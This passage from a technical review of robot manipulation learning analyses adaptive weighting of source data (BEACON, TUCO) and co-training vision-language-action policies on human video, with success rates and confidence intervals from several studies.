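BEACON, which Zhang and colleagues released in May 2026 and later revised, applies adaptive weighting to robot arms controlled from camera images. Unlike AdaptDICE, it trains one diffusion policy on source and target actions together, so if an unsuitable piece of source data gets a high weight, the policy learns the wrong action directly from it.

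### How BEACON sets its weights

BEACON cuts each demonstration into overlapping windows, each with two observations and 16 actions, and gives every window its own weight qᵢ. It chooses the weights and the policy's parameters θ together, to minimize

Σ qᵢ(ℓᵢ(θ) + λ_d dᵢ) + λ₁‖q − p⁰‖₁ + λ₂‖q‖₂² + γ × (largest weight) × R(θ).

This is the practical objective of Awasthi and colleagues, adapted to diffusion policies. ℓᵢ is the policy's loss on window i, and dᵢ is a discrepancy score, which is zero for target windows. The λ₂ term discourages very uneven weights, and R(θ) penalizes large parameters. In most runs λ_d is about 0.1, and λ₁ and λ₂ are about 0.01.

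BEACON computes the discrepancy score from the policy's own features, the list of numbers that the policy's encoder produces from the images and gripper readings in a window. It divides the average distance from a source window to its four to six nearest target windows by the average distance between target windows and their own nearest neighbors. A score of 1 means the source window is as close to the target data as a typical target window is, and a score of 4 means it is four times as far away.

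Scores can be well above 1 even without a serious mismatch. A new window starts at every time step, so the nearest neighbors of a target window are often the windows just before and after it in the same demonstration. The divisor may then reflect the small changes between frames rather than the much larger differences between demonstrations. This inflates all the scores by the same factor, so their order doesn't change.

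Training repeats four steps:

1. Recompute the scores, because the encoder has changed.
2. Go through the data once and lower each weight by 0.01 times the gradient of the objective, which is mainly ℓᵢ + λ_d dᵢ + 2λ₂qᵢ.
3. Shift all the weights by a common amount, within their limits, so that they add up to a fixed total.
4. Train the policy on the weighted loss for a set number of batches.

Because of step 3, only differences between windows matter. If two source windows have equal losses but scores of 1 and 4, each pass widens the gap between their weights by about 0.01 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.003. After 600 passes, the gap is about 1.7.

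The weights change so slowly that training ends long before they reach the minimum of the objective. If losses and scores stayed fixed, 600 passes would move them 1 − (1 − 0.0002)⁶⁰⁰, or about 11 percent, of the way there. Slow updates may be an advantage. Strict stacking success was 60 percent with them and 52 percent when Zhang and colleagues solved for the best weights exactly at each update, but 100 rollouts per policy are too few to establish a difference of that size.

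### What the constraints allow

Being able to return to target-only training would give a learner some protection against a bad source, but BEACON's limits on the weights prevent this in the simulated experiments. No weight may exceed about 5, and the weights must add up to n + αm, where n and m are the numbers of target and source windows and α is between 0.4 and 0.5.

With 500 source and 20 target demonstrations of similar length, there are 25 source windows for every target window. At α = 0.45, the total weight per target window is

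1 + 0.45 × 25 = 12.25.

The target window can take at most 5 of the total weight of 12.25, so at least 7.25, or 59 percent, has to go to the source, however poor the source data are. BEACON can move weight from one source window to another, but it cannot exclude the source data entirely.

The reported weights are consistent with this calculation. At the end of a block-stacking run, the average weight was 1.93 for target windows and 0.46 for source windows. The source share was therefore about

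25 × 0.46 / (25 × 0.46 + 1.93) ≈ 86 percent.

The starting point and the slow updates matter more than the cap in explaining why the source's share of the weight stayed so high. Both averages began at about 0.5, which is close to pooling the data and gives the source 96 percent of the weight. The cap did not keep the share high, since the largest weight in any of the 12 reported runs was 63 percent of the cap.

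In the original method, the λ₁ term pulls the weights toward target-only training. In BEACON it has no effect, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. No weight can be smaller than its reference value in p⁰, and the weights must add up to a fixed total, so their total distance from the reference always equals that fixed total minus the sum of the reference values.

The constraints also prevent the theoretical guarantee from applying. The Best-Effort Adaptation bound requires ‖q − p⁰‖₁ to be below 1 once the weights are rescaled to sum to one, so the source data must receive less than half of the total weight. The paper confirms that the source data receive more weight than the target data and that the condition fails.

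#### The separate sampling mixture

The source data's share of the training loss may differ from its 86 percent share of the weight, because BEACON draws its policy batches from a fixed mixture of source and target windows and then multiplies each loss by its weight. The paper does not give the proportions of this mixture. If they matched the dataset sizes, the source would supply 86 percent of the weighted loss. If batches were half source and half target, it would supply 0.46/(0.46 + 1.93), or 19 percent.

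Even sampling also greatly lowers the minimum share of the loss that the constraints allow for source data. When every target weight is at the cap of 5, the source weights average 7.25/25 = 0.29, so source data contributes about 5 percent of the loss. The hand-set sampling mixture may therefore protect the target more than the learned weights do.

The real-robot experiments use 40 target demonstrations, which gives 12.5 source windows per target window. At α = 0.4, the source data must receive at least one sixth of the total weight. Below α = 0.32, it could in principle receive none. The constraint is looser on the real robot than in simulation because Zhang and colleagues used smaller values of α there.

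### Results in simulation

The simulated experiments use a Franka Panda arm in robosuite. In block stacking, the arm puts a small cube on a larger one. In mug cleanup, it opens a drawer, puts a mug inside and closes the drawer. In threading, it pushes a thin rod through a small opening. The target differs from the source in scene texture, or in texture and camera viewpoint. Each policy gets 100 rollouts, from the same starting states for every method.

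The following success rates are for the harder gap, where both texture and viewpoint change. Strict stacking requires the cube to stay in place for five consecutive frames or to be in place at the end.

| Training | Strict stacking | Threading |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 0% | 0% |
| Target-only | 20% | 16% |
| Fixed co-training | 16% | 14% |
| Tuned uniform source weight | 37% | 18% |
| BEACON | 60% | 33% |

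Fixed co-training scored below target-only training on both stacking and threading. These are the two results that could show negative transfer, but neither establishes it. The stacking difference is within the margin of error calculated earlier, and the 95 percent interval for threading runs from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 8. The stacking result also depends on the definition of success. If a cube that is on top in any single frame counts, fixed co-training scores higher, with 26 percent against 23 percent for target-only training.

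The gains from BEACON are much clearer. The interval for its improvement over target-only training is about 28 to 52 points on stacking and 5 to 29 points on threading. These intervals assume that the rollouts are independent, and they cover only the particular networks tested because the tables don't include the variation across training seeds.

The experiments therefore show that BEACON can get more out of useful source data, but they provide little evidence about harmful source data, because fixed co-training never clearly hurt performance. The simulated domains also differ only visually. The arm and its physics are the same, so every source action is correct for the target robot. None of the simulated tests includes the mismatch between command and motion that made a UR5's demonstrations misleading for a Franka arm.

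Zhang and colleagues also raised the number of target demonstrations for stacking from 20 to 80, and success improved. Training on target demonstrations alone normally improves with more data too, so this result does not show that the source data remained useful.

### One tuned weight or many individual weights

On strict stacking, choosing a better common source weight accounts for 21 points of the 44-point gap between fixed co-training and BEACON. The researchers tried six values, chose a weight of 8, and used it for every simulated task.

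The chosen value means that the source data needed more weight. If batches are half source and half target, and target windows have a weight of 1, a source weight of 8 gives the source 8/9, or 89 percent, of the loss. This corresponds to a mixing ratio of w ≈ 0.11, which is within the search range of 0.04 to 0.2 that Lei and colleagues suggest for 20 target and 500 source demonstrations. The example settings in *beact*, a code repository by zatpds that implements the same methods, weight the two losses equally (w = 0.5), well outside that range. The weak result of fixed co-training may therefore come from a poor choice of ratio.

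BEACON still beat the tuned uniform baseline by 23 points on stacking, with an interval of about 10 to 36, and by 15 points on threading, with an interval of about 3 to 27. The threading comparison is more reliable because the researchers tuned neither method on that task. They tuned both by their success on stacking, where a lucky score was more likely to favor BEACON because it had four adjustable coefficients and the baseline had one.

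To test how much of this comes from scoring each window individually, the researchers replaced every source window's discrepancy score with the average and left the rest of the method unchanged. Strict stacking success was 51 percent in this ablation, against 60 percent with individual scores. The interval for the 9-point difference runs from about −5 to +23 points, so the difference could be chance. The weights in the ablation still vary with each window's loss, so it isolates the effect of individual scores, not of individual weights as a whole.

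Another version of BEACON gives further reason to doubt that individual scores are needed. It assigns every source window the same score, an estimate of the labeled discrepancy from the Best-Effort Adaptation bound. This estimate is computed once, before training, by searching among policies close to a target-only one. This version reached 58 percent, the same as a version that scores windows with a domain classifier.

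Much of BEACON's advantage over a tuned uniform weight may therefore come from features these versions share. All of them let the target weights grow during training and reduce the weight of windows that the policy predicts badly. Comparing BEACON with a uniform source weight that follows its average weights over time would separate the effect of this schedule from that of choosing among windows.

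### What the weights respond to

The discrepancy score compares observations and ignores actions. A source window that looks right but contains an unsuitable command gets a low discrepancy, and so a high weight, unless its imitation loss is large. In the runs with two sources, the weights within each source correlated strongly with the discrepancy score (−0.91 to −0.99) but only weakly with the loss (−0.04 to −0.29). BEACON would therefore probably miss a systematic difference in commands between two arms that look alike. As with ADVISOR, even the weak signal from the loss disappears once the policy can predict the wrong commands accurately.

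The source weights also vary much more within demonstrations than between them, with 78 to 96 percent of the variation lying within individual demonstrations. Stretches with a weight below 0.05 typically last only five or six frames. In the real-robot stacking runs, high weights tend to fall on the slow placement near the end, and low weights on the faster movement before it.

Zhang and colleagues interpret this pattern as the learned weights distinguishing phases of the task, but arm speed is a simpler explanation. A slow movement produces many nearly identical target windows, so a source window from the same phase is likely to have close neighbors among them. A fast movement leaves the target windows far apart, which raises the score even if the source action is correct. The extra weight on placement may still help, since stacking usually requires the most precision there. A baseline that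 weights windows by arm speed alone would show whether BEACON detects mismatch or mainly emphasizes slow, precise phases.

### Results on the real robot

The real-robot experiments use 500 simulated source demonstrations, 40 real ones and 20 rollouts per policy. The tasks include stacking, mug cleanup and using the gripper to roll a football over a ridge inside an open suitcase. In the football task, both the physics and the appearance differ from the source. Averaged over the tasks, the score was 0.08 for target-only training, 0.49 for fixed co-training and 0.79 for BEACON. These scores are not pure success rates, because mug cleanup gives half credit for partial completion.

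Target-only training completed only one of 20 relaxed stacking rollouts, a baseline too low to reveal negative transfer. The source data clearly helped, but the experiment cannot show how BEACON performs when the target-only policy is already good.

BEACON's advantage over fixed co-training is probably real. With 20 rollouts on each of three tasks, the interval for the average difference runs from about 14 to 46 percentage points. The advantage on individual tasks is less certain. On relaxed stacking, BEACON succeeded in 15 of 20 rollouts and fixed co-training in eight, which gives a p-value of about 0.054 under Fisher's exact test. The real-robot experiments have no tuned uniform baseline, so part of the gain could again come from a better overall weight.

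BEACON also did better when objects started outside the area covered by the real demonstrations. Target-only training never succeeded there. In stacking, fixed co-training succeeded in three of 20 rollouts and BEACON in nine. In the football task, source data can help because the simulated demonstrations cover the whole left compartment of the suitcase, while the real ones leave out its left end, where the tests take place. A similarity score may still give simulated windows from the left end low weights, because the target data contain no close match. The lower limit on total source weight may then help by keeping the learner from discarding too much source data.

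Setting up the method required real-robot rollouts as well as real demonstrations. The researchers tuned the coefficients one at a time by their success on real-robot stacking, then used them unchanged for the other two tasks. As a starting point that takes less work, they suggest setting α and λ_d from the scores and losses of a target-only policy, or choosing them by the loss on held-out target demonstrations, but they have not reported results with either approach. The added computation is a smaller burden. A training epoch took 40.3 seconds on block stacking, against 38.7 for co-training, but up to 4.2 times as long as co-training on the largest dataset.

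Zhang and colleagues state two main limits. All their tasks involve slow interactions in which momentum hardly matters, and faster ones could widen the gaps in both appearance and action. They also assume that real data are scarce, although a laboratory may have many real demonstrations from other setups that could serve as another source.

### Weights for two sources

A multi-source version, MS-BEACON, adds a weight for each source dataset, and these dataset weights sum to one. The total weight of a source window is its own weight multiplied by its dataset's weight. In the real-robot experiments, the 500 source demonstrations came equally from two simulated environments with different textures.

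On stacking, MS-BEACON gave a weight of 0.98 to the source closer to the target and 0.02 to the other. On mug cleanup, the weights were 0.70 and 0.30, even though the sources' average discrepancies differed by only about 0.1 percent (4.276 and 4.281). The researchers tried 129 combinations of coefficients, and none changed which source got more weight on either task. This shows that the choice is stable for a given set of scores, but testing whether the higher-weighted source leads to a better policy would require training on each source alone.

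MS-BEACON completed 17 of 20 stacking rollouts under the relaxed definition of success, compared with 15 for the single-source version. Under the strict definition, both completed 11. On mug cleanup, MS-BEACON scored 0.80 and the single-source version scored 0.78. These differences are far too small to establish a benefit. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to greater visual diversity, but a source with 2 percent of the source weight can add little diversity. If the gain on stacking is real, it more likely came from access to a closer source.

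### Aligning features instead of weighting data

BEACON's other two baselines align the policy's source and target features without adjusting the data weights. One penalizes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two sets of features that is zero when their distributions match. The other uses unbalanced optimal transport (UOT), which penalizes how far the source features must move to match the target features but allows some to remain unmatched. The UOT baseline also pairs moments from similar stages of the task.

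In simulation, the MMD penalty did nearly as well as BEACON. With changes in texture and viewpoint, it scored 54 percent on strict stacking, against BEACON's 60, and 28 percent on threading, against BEACON's 33. BEACON led by an average of about 4 points over all three tasks and both visual gaps, using the relaxed definition for stacking, with an interval from roughly −1 to 9. These tests do not show that weighting works better than alignment when the gap is purely visual.

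BEACON also brings the features closer together, though its objective has no alignment term. The researchers measured this for the texture gap, using MMD and a simple classifier that predicts the domain. The table gives the results for stacking. Guessing would produce a classifier error of 0.5.

| Training | MMD between features | Classifier error | Strict success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed co-training | 0.534 | 0.00 | 25% |
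| UOT penalty | 0.124 | 0.00 | 48% |
| BEACON | 0.168 | 0.13 | 77% |
| MMD penalty | 0.082 | 0.58 | 72% |

The MMD penalty aligned features most closely, but its success was 5 points lower than BEACON's, a difference within the margin of error. UOT is better evidence that close alignment is not enough for high success. Its features were more closely aligned than BEACON's by the MMD measure, yet its success was 29 points lower, with an interval of about 16 to 42.

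Alignment was less successful on the real robot, where the physics also differed. The policy trained with the MMD penalty completed 11 of 20 relaxed stacking rollouts, while BEACON completed 15. From unfamiliar starting positions, the MMD policy completed three, no more than fixed co-training, while BEACON completed nine. The samples are small, but the results fit the earlier finding that a policy needs to distinguish domains that require different actions.

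Lei and colleagues found no average benefit from optimal transport either. In their real-robot tests, co-training with an optimal-transport penalty succeeded in 105 of 270 rollouts and plain co-training in 104. Their version did not pair moments from similar stages, so it is not quite the same baseline. In simulation, alignment helped when the mixing ratio was in a good range and often hurt when one domain dominated the training data. Researchers therefore still need to choose the ratio well when they use an alignment penalty.

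### Removing demonstrations altogether

*TUCO* gives each source demonstration a weight of one or zero. It starts from CUPID's estimates of how each demonstration affects recorded target rollouts. CUPID sums these effects into a single score, so it may select several demonstrations that all support the same rollouts. *TUCO* also accounts for how each demonstration's effects vary across rollouts, and favors demonstrations whose pattern of effects is missing from the selected set.

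Suppose there are four successful rollouts. Demonstrations A and B both support the first two, and demonstration C supports the first and third, all equally strongly. CUPID gives all three the same score. Once *TUCO* has selected A, it ranks C above B. However, its redundancy measure ignores the sign of a pattern. A demonstration that supports only the third and fourth rollouts has exactly the opposite pattern to A, so it counts as just as redundant as B, even though it supports the two rollouts that A doesn't.

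In the simulated tests, the source and target were two different simulators, and each result averages three training seeds with 250 rollouts per seed. Adding the whole source pool raised success on Peg, a peg-insertion task with 500 target demonstrations. With 1,000 target demonstrations each, it raised success only slightly on StackCube and lowered it on CupCake, a reported case of negative transfer. The best selected subset did better than the full pool on all three tasks, by 8.4 points on Peg, 10.2 on StackCube and 5.8 on CupCake. Most of this gain comes from CUPID's scores, since *TUCO* improved on them by an average of only 2.1 points.

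On the real robot, each task had ten target demonstrations and a pool of 1,200 simulated ones. Each selection method chose 600 from this pool. The table gives success rates across 40 rollouts.

| Training data | Peg | StackCube | CupCake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target-only | 15% | 35% | 0% |
| Target and all 1,200 source | 17.5% | 40% | 20% |
| Target and random 600 | 7.5% | 57.5% | 12.5% |
| Target and 600 chosen by CUPID | 75% | 65% | 80% |
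| Target and 600 chosen by *TUCO* | 82.5% | 75% | 100% |

After a correction for multiple tests, *TUCO* significantly outperformed the full pool on all three tasks and random selection on Peg and CupCake. The share of batches drawn from each domain was the same for every selection method, so the differences came from which demonstrations were chosen. The significance tests account for chance in the rollouts but not for variation between training runs.

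Choosing data by similarity to successful rollouts gave the lowest score on Peg, with two successes in 40 trials compared with six for target-only training. This could be negative transfer from a poor selection rule, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The ten target demonstrations were successful real-robot rollouts of a policy trained in simulation, rather than human demonstrations, and the same rollouts supplied the scores. The target data therefore showed behavior that the simulated data could already teach. Human demonstrations in a different style might give a less useful ranking, and a team whose simulated policy never succeeds on the real robot could not use this procedure.

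In these simulated experiments, *TUCO*, like BEACON, cannot reject the whole source, because it must fill a fixed quota of source demonstrations. It first selects those with a positive estimated effect on success. If there are too few, it fills the remaining places with the best of the rest, even if their estimated effect is negative. This happened on all three simulated tasks when the quota was 75 percent of the pool. On CupCake, success was 49.5 percent at that quota and 54.5 percent at a quota of 25 percent. *TUCO* could reject the whole source if its filter also decided how many demonstrations to keep.

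## Human video and large mixed robot datasets

AdaptDICE and BEACON train a policy for one task from a fairly small dataset. Many robotics teams now start from a large policy that has already learned hundreds of tasks, often on several kinds of robot. Such a policy may have learned what different bodies have in common, and extra demonstrations from a new source could then help it without careful weighting.

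These large policies are usually vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA starts as a model trained on images and text, then learns from demonstrations to turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot actions.

### How broad pretraining changes the value of human video

The best evidence that breadth of robot pretraining matters comes from *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), which compares six versions of π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. The first had no robot pretraining. The next four learned from 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the available combinations of scene and task, all on the kinds of robot used in the tests. The sixth also learned from many other kinds of robot. A smaller share of the combinations probably also meant fewer demonstrations, so the experiment may not separate the effect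 of variety from that of quantity.

The researchers fine-tuned each version twice, once on robot demonstrations of the most similar task and once on an equal mix of those demonstrations and human video. The people in the videos wore cameras on their heads and wrists, and software converted their hand movements into the format of the robot's gripper movements. The researchers treated the human as one more robot in training and added no extra term to align the two. Each test used a situation that appeared only in the 14 hours of human video. The table gives the scores for the version with the broadest pretraining.

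| Task | What only the human video showed | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The test kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The test bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting the eggs by color | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows are success rates, and the last two measure how many items the robot placed correctly. Each score comes from 20 to 40 rollouts. Assuming only 20 rollouts, the 95 percent interval for the spice-rack gain is about 10 to 68 points. The dresser gain is less certain, with an interval from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 54.

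The paper shows the other versions' scores only in charts. Human video did not help without robot pretraining or with pretraining on 25 percent of the combinations, but it produced large gains at 75 and 100 percent. Adding other robots to the pretraining increased these gains. On the dresser task, human video did not help any version pretrained on 50 percent of the combinations or fewer, a result Kareer and colleagues describe as "potentially even negative transfer".

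This is weak evidence of harm. Only the strongest version of the robot-only policy began to generalize to the unfamiliar bedroom, and it succeeded 25 percent of the time. The weaker versions had little room to do worse, and a small drop would rarely show up in 20 to 40 rollouts. The study also tested only situations missing from the robot data, leaving out tasks that the robot already did well, where any harm from human video would be easier to see.

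To explain the gains, the researchers plotted the model's internal features for human and robot data. The two sets formed separate clusters without robot pretraining and overlapped more as pretraining broadened. Separate clusters resemble Lei and colleagues' disjoint regime, in which source data neither help nor harm. The researchers did not vary the overlap while holding pretraining fixed, so the plots show only that overlap and transfer increased together.

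Human video also had much the same effect as data from another robot. For the table-clearing task, the researchers collected 400 demonstrations on a UR5 arm and used them to help train a different arm. Both the UR5 data and the human video beat the baseline, but neither did as well as data from the target robot.

### What other robots' data do to familiar tasks

*A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, 2026), a larger study at the Toyota Research Institute, did test familiar tasks. It compared 89 policies over 58,000 simulated rollouts and 2,835 real ones. The baseline was a VLA that had already learned from images and text. Its only robot data was 523 hours of demonstrations on the target robot, a pair of Franka arms, covering 403 tasks.

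They added five types of data, three of them in two forms each. None significantly changed success on familiar tasks under familiar conditions, but differences appeared on new tasks and under changes in lighting, textures and camera settings.

| Added data | Effect on new tasks or conditions |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers about images | Helped |
| Written descriptions of the target robot's own motions | Helped |
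| 1,150 hours of demonstrations from 12 other robot setups | Helped |
| Human video with written descriptions | Helped |
| Human video converted into learned action codes | Helped only when target-robot data were scarce |
| Robot actions converted into discrete tokens | No overall benefit, and one format hurt success on new tasks |

The harmful format, called FAST, compresses a sequence of robot actions into tokens with almost no loss of detail. The harm also appeared when the tokens encoded only the target robot's actions, so mismatched domains probably did not cause it. Adding other robots' actions in the same format significantly improved the result. Lin and colleagues suggest that learning such precise tokens diverts training from features that generalize.

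Lin and colleagues also compared training on everything at once, using the extra data only in a first phase, and using it in both phases. Demonstrations from other robots helped most when used only in the first phase. The researchers suggest that these demonstrations teach the policy general visual and motor features, after which it benefits from specializing in its own robot. This schedule is a form of weighting, with a source share of 40 percent in the first phase and zero in the second.

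The result on familiar tasks doesn't rule out a loss of 3 or 4 percentage points. Each policy had 50 rollouts on each of 13 familiar tasks, or 650 in total. If the true success rate is about 70 percent and the researchers compare all six pairs among the baseline and the three training schedules, their correction for multiple tests requires a difference of about 7 points for significance.

The mixing ratio also affected the result. In a separate test that added image questions and answers, a larger share of added data lowered success on familiar tasks, while a very small share lost much of the benefit on new ones. The researchers chose 90% target data and 10% added data for most sources, but 60% and 40% for data from other robots in the first phase. Sampling in proportion to hours would have made the target share in the mix with other robots 523/(523 + 1,150) ≈ 31%, so raising it to 60% made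 each target hour count about 3.3 times as much as a source hour.

### Everyday video without robot pretraining

*What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* found that human video can help a policy even without broad robot pretraining. The policy started with a pretrained image encoder, but the rest of the network learned from scratch. The human data were 28 hours of people cooking, moving naturally rather than imitating a robot. Several cameras filmed each scene, so the researchers could calculate hand positions accurately.

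They trained policies for six tasks, such as stacking and pouring, and tested them with new objects and backgrounds. The target-only baseline was the same network trained only on the robot's demonstrations of the task.

| Robot demonstrations per task | Robot-only | With human video | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 12.0% | 41.7% | 29.7 points |
| 250 | 32.5% | 53.6% | 21.1 points |
| 500 | 53.6% | 66.1% | 12.5 points |

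The gain shrinks with more robot data, as in Wang and colleagues' image experiments. The study stops at 500 demonstrations, so it does not show whether the gain would eventually disappear or become a loss.

#### Separate parts for each body

The policy shares most of its network between humans and robots but uses separate small networks to read and produce each body's actions. With 150 robot demonstrations per task, sharing those small networks too cut average success from 41.5 to 17.5 percent. Compressing each image into a single summary vector instead cut average success to 14.7 percent. The researchers argue that natural human motion differs so much from robot motion that the policy has to specialize.

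*Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) similarly keeps separate action encoders and decoders around the shared part of a model that predicts both video and actions. It does this because mismatched human actions can corrupt what the shared part learns about motion.

On the picking task, the version with one summary vector never succeeded, while the robot-only policy succeeded in 30 percent of 60 rollouts. The difference is far too large to be chance, but it does not establish negative transfer because the robot-only policy used the better network.

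#### Hand labels and cameras

Poor hand labels removed much of the benefit. Labels from a single-camera hand tracker lowered average success from 41.5 to 24.7 percent, still about twice the robot-only score. When the researchers added random errors to the accurate labels on two tasks, success fell from 48.3 to 30.0 percent with errors half as large as the tracker's, and to 20.0 percent with errors of the same size. On one of these tasks, turning an object to a new orientation, even the noisiest labels gave 16.7 percent success, compared with 11.7 percent for robot data alone.

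Camera mismatch had a similar effect. When objects appeared at very different sizes in the human and robot images, the co-trained policy succeeded 25.0 percent of the time on one task, about the same as the robot-only policy's 26.2 percent. In these tests, bad human video didn't improve the policy or clearly make it worse. The separate action networks may have limited the harm, since the robot's output network never trains on human actions.

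### A pretrained policy that human video made worse

In *Human-to-Robot Transfer via Bridging Representation and Action Space in VLAs*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) found that neither robot pretraining nor separate action networks prevented harm in their experiments. They fine-tuned a robot-pretrained VLA for a humanoid robot with five-fingered hands. In the first experiment, the robot data showed the robot moving objects such as cups and dolls, and human video introduced a box, a ball and a towel. In the second, the robot data showed only pick-and-place tasks, and human video introduced opening and closing an air fryer.

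The scores run from 0 to 100 and give partial credit, such as 30 for reaching the object and 60 for grasping it.

| Training | Familiar object (doll) | New objects | Familiar skill (moving a box) | New skills (air fryer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot data only | 55.0 | 12.0 | 80.5 | 0.0 |
| Human data only | 31.5 | 29.1 | 0.0 | 29.0 |
| Plain co-training | 18.0 | 8.0 | 16.5 | 0.0 |
| Co-training with one action format | 30.0 | 27.2 | 70.5 | 0.0 |
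| H2RB, the new method | 49.0 | 51.8 | 81.0 | 62.7 |

Plain co-training lowered the score on the familiar object by 37 points and on the familiar skill by 64. Each score comes from 20 rollouts, and the paper does not report their spread. Even assuming the largest spread the averages allow, the 95 percent intervals are losses of about 9 to 65 points for the object and 40 to 88 points for the skill. This is the clearest negative transfer in the camera-based experiments discussed so far. Each condition had only one trained policy, but a 64-point drop would be surprisingly large for chance differences between training runs. The 4-point drop on new objects could easily be due to chance.

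The co-trained policy may have performed worse because it trained less on the robot data. Every policy had the same number of training steps, and co-training weighted the two domains equally, so the co-trained policy trained on robot examples about half as often as the robot-only policy. In the first experiment, that would have meant roughly 20 passes through the robot data instead of 40. But H2RB also split its training equally and scored 49.0 and 81.0 on the familiar tasks, so the reduced robot training probably explains little of the drop in performance.

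#### What changed the outcome

H2RB differs from plain co-training in two ways. First, it compresses human and robot motions into a shared set of codes, then uses a separate decoder to turn the codes back into each body's motion. The policy learns to predict the codes. Second, it trains the image features to predict the positions of the wrist and fingertips, which have the same meaning for a human hand and a robot hand.

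Predicting hand positions raised the score on new objects from 27.2 to 34.7 but left the score on new skills at zero. Adding the codes raised the scores to 43.3 on new objects and 49.7 on new skills. A further term that brought the human and robot codes closer together raised them to 51.8 and 62.7. Much of these scores is partial credit, since H2RB fully completed only 12.2 percent of the rollouts with new objects and 30 percent of those with new skills.

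Dropping the human data would have avoided the loss on familiar tasks but left the robot with no example of opening the air fryer. With equal domain weights, H2RB learned the new skills while keeping the old ones. Park and colleagues did not test other weights, so a smaller share of human data might also have reduced the harm from plain co-training.

#### Why the studies disagree

Park and colleagues' results conflict with those of the other two human-video studies. Kareer and colleagues saw large gains from plain co-training in a pretrained model. In the everyday-video study, separate action networks helped, but Park and colleagues' plain co-training used separate networks and did worse than their version with one action format.

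The training setups may account for some of the disagreement. Park and colleagues froze the image and language parts of their model, so those parts could not adapt to pictures of human hands, whereas the whole network in the everyday-video study could adapt. The five-fingered robot hands may also have been harder to control than simple grippers. In Kareer and colleagues' study, only the robot data taught the policy when to open and close its gripper, so errors in tracking human fingers could not affect that part of the action.

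The amount and variety of pretraining may also have differed. Someone who believes that scale solves the problem could say that Park and colleagues' model needed more pretraining. At present, any failure can be attributed to too little pretraining, so this claim will be hard to test until researchers can measure in advance how broad pretraining must be.

Park and colleagues tried broader training on 14,548 episodes from humans and several robots, which raised H2RB's scores to 57.2 on new objects and 81.7 on new skills. They also adapted the broadly trained model to a second robot, using only that robot's demonstrations. The second robot succeeded in 72 percent of trials when the broader training included human data and 64 percent when it did not. With 50 trials each, the interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of 26. There is no sign of harm in this result,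 but it leaves open whether broader training would have made plain co-training safe.

### More kinds of robots or matching demonstrations

*Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* found that variety helps with some kinds of mismatch more than others, contrary to what the argument from scale assumes. The study compared versions of π0.5 fine-tuned on source datasets of equal size but different composition. More varied camera positions and scenes raised success by an average of 17 percent, while more varied arms and grippers raised it only from 42 to 44 percent.

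To handle differences between robots' bodies, the researchers paired demonstrations in which two robots do the same task along similar paths. They found these pairs with dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses the timing of one recording to line it up as closely as possible with another. Policies trained on matched pairs did about 23 points better than those trained on unmatched demonstrations, probably because the pairs show how one robot's motion corresponds to another's, which a policy otherwise has to learn without direct examples.

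The paper also recommends choosing arms and grippers that fill specific gaps in the data instead of collecting as many kinds as possible. The scores do not support this advice, since with matched paths, targeted selection reached 62 percent and broad selection reached 64.

On real robots, policies trained only on BRIDGE, an existing dataset from another robot, failed every rollout of two tasks. Adding matched demonstrations raised success in a toy kitchen to up to 75 percent for putting a strawberry in a pot and 65 percent for stacking blocks. Because policies trained on BRIDGE alone never succeeded, this test shows that matching can make a source useful, but not whether it prevents harm.

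It is also unclear whether the study has a true target-only baseline. The paper describes "target-only" training in one place as using a few target demonstrations and no source data, and in another as fine-tuning on the robot that the skill comes from. The results support matched over unmatched data, but they don't establish how either compares with training on the target robot alone.

### Whether scale makes weighting unnecessary

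Kareer and colleagues make the best case that broader pretraining can reduce the need for adaptive weighting. They used an equal mix of human and robot data with no alignment method, and human video helped more as pretraining broadened. Broader pretraining sometimes improved the robot-only policy and still increased the benefit of human video, even though a stronger baseline usually leaves less to gain. If that trend continues, collecting more varied data may help a team more than developing a new weighting rule.

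However, an equal mix is also a choice of weights. In all five studies, the researchers chose how much the target robot's data should count.

| Study | Share of training examples from the target robot |
|---|---|
| Kareer and colleagues | 50% during fine-tuning |
| Lin and colleagues | 60% with other robots in the first phase; 90% with most other sources |
| *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* | 50% |
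| *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* | 50% |
| Park and colleagues | 50% on average |

The equal split in the everyday-video study gave robot data far more weight than pooling would have, because the human dataset was much larger. The data-analogies researchers also divided the source half of their main mixture by hand, taking 60 percent from Open X-Embodiment and 40 percent from matched demonstrations. They then adjusted the Open X-Embodiment part so that common cameras and grippers did not dominate.

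The researchers also selected the data before any weighting. Lin and colleagues used a curated part of Open X-Embodiment and removed human clips of activities such as walking or laughing. Kareer and colleagues asked people to repeat each task and keep their hands in view, then paired the video with the most similar robot task. These results show what a pretrained model can do with carefully chosen human data and may not carry over to a large, unfiltered collection.

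This reply shows that weights still matter, but not that adaptive weights are better than hand-set ones. Kareer and colleagues saw gains and Park and colleagues saw losses at the same 50 percent share, so the ratio alone does not determine whether human video helps. None of the five studies compared its chosen mix with weights learned from the data. Re-Mix and ProMix beat uniform weights on large robot collections, although neither method targets a single robot.

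A direct test of whether scale makes weighting unnecessary would repeat Kareer and colleagues' experiment with target-only training, an equal mix, a tuned mix and adaptive weights at each level of pretraining. It would need to include familiar tasks as well as new ones, because Park and colleagues found the largest losses on tasks the robot could already do. If scale does make weighting unnecessary, the equal mix should catch up with the tuned and adaptively weighted mixes as pretraining broadens, without falling below target-only training on familiar tasks.

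## Using only part of what a source demonstration teaches

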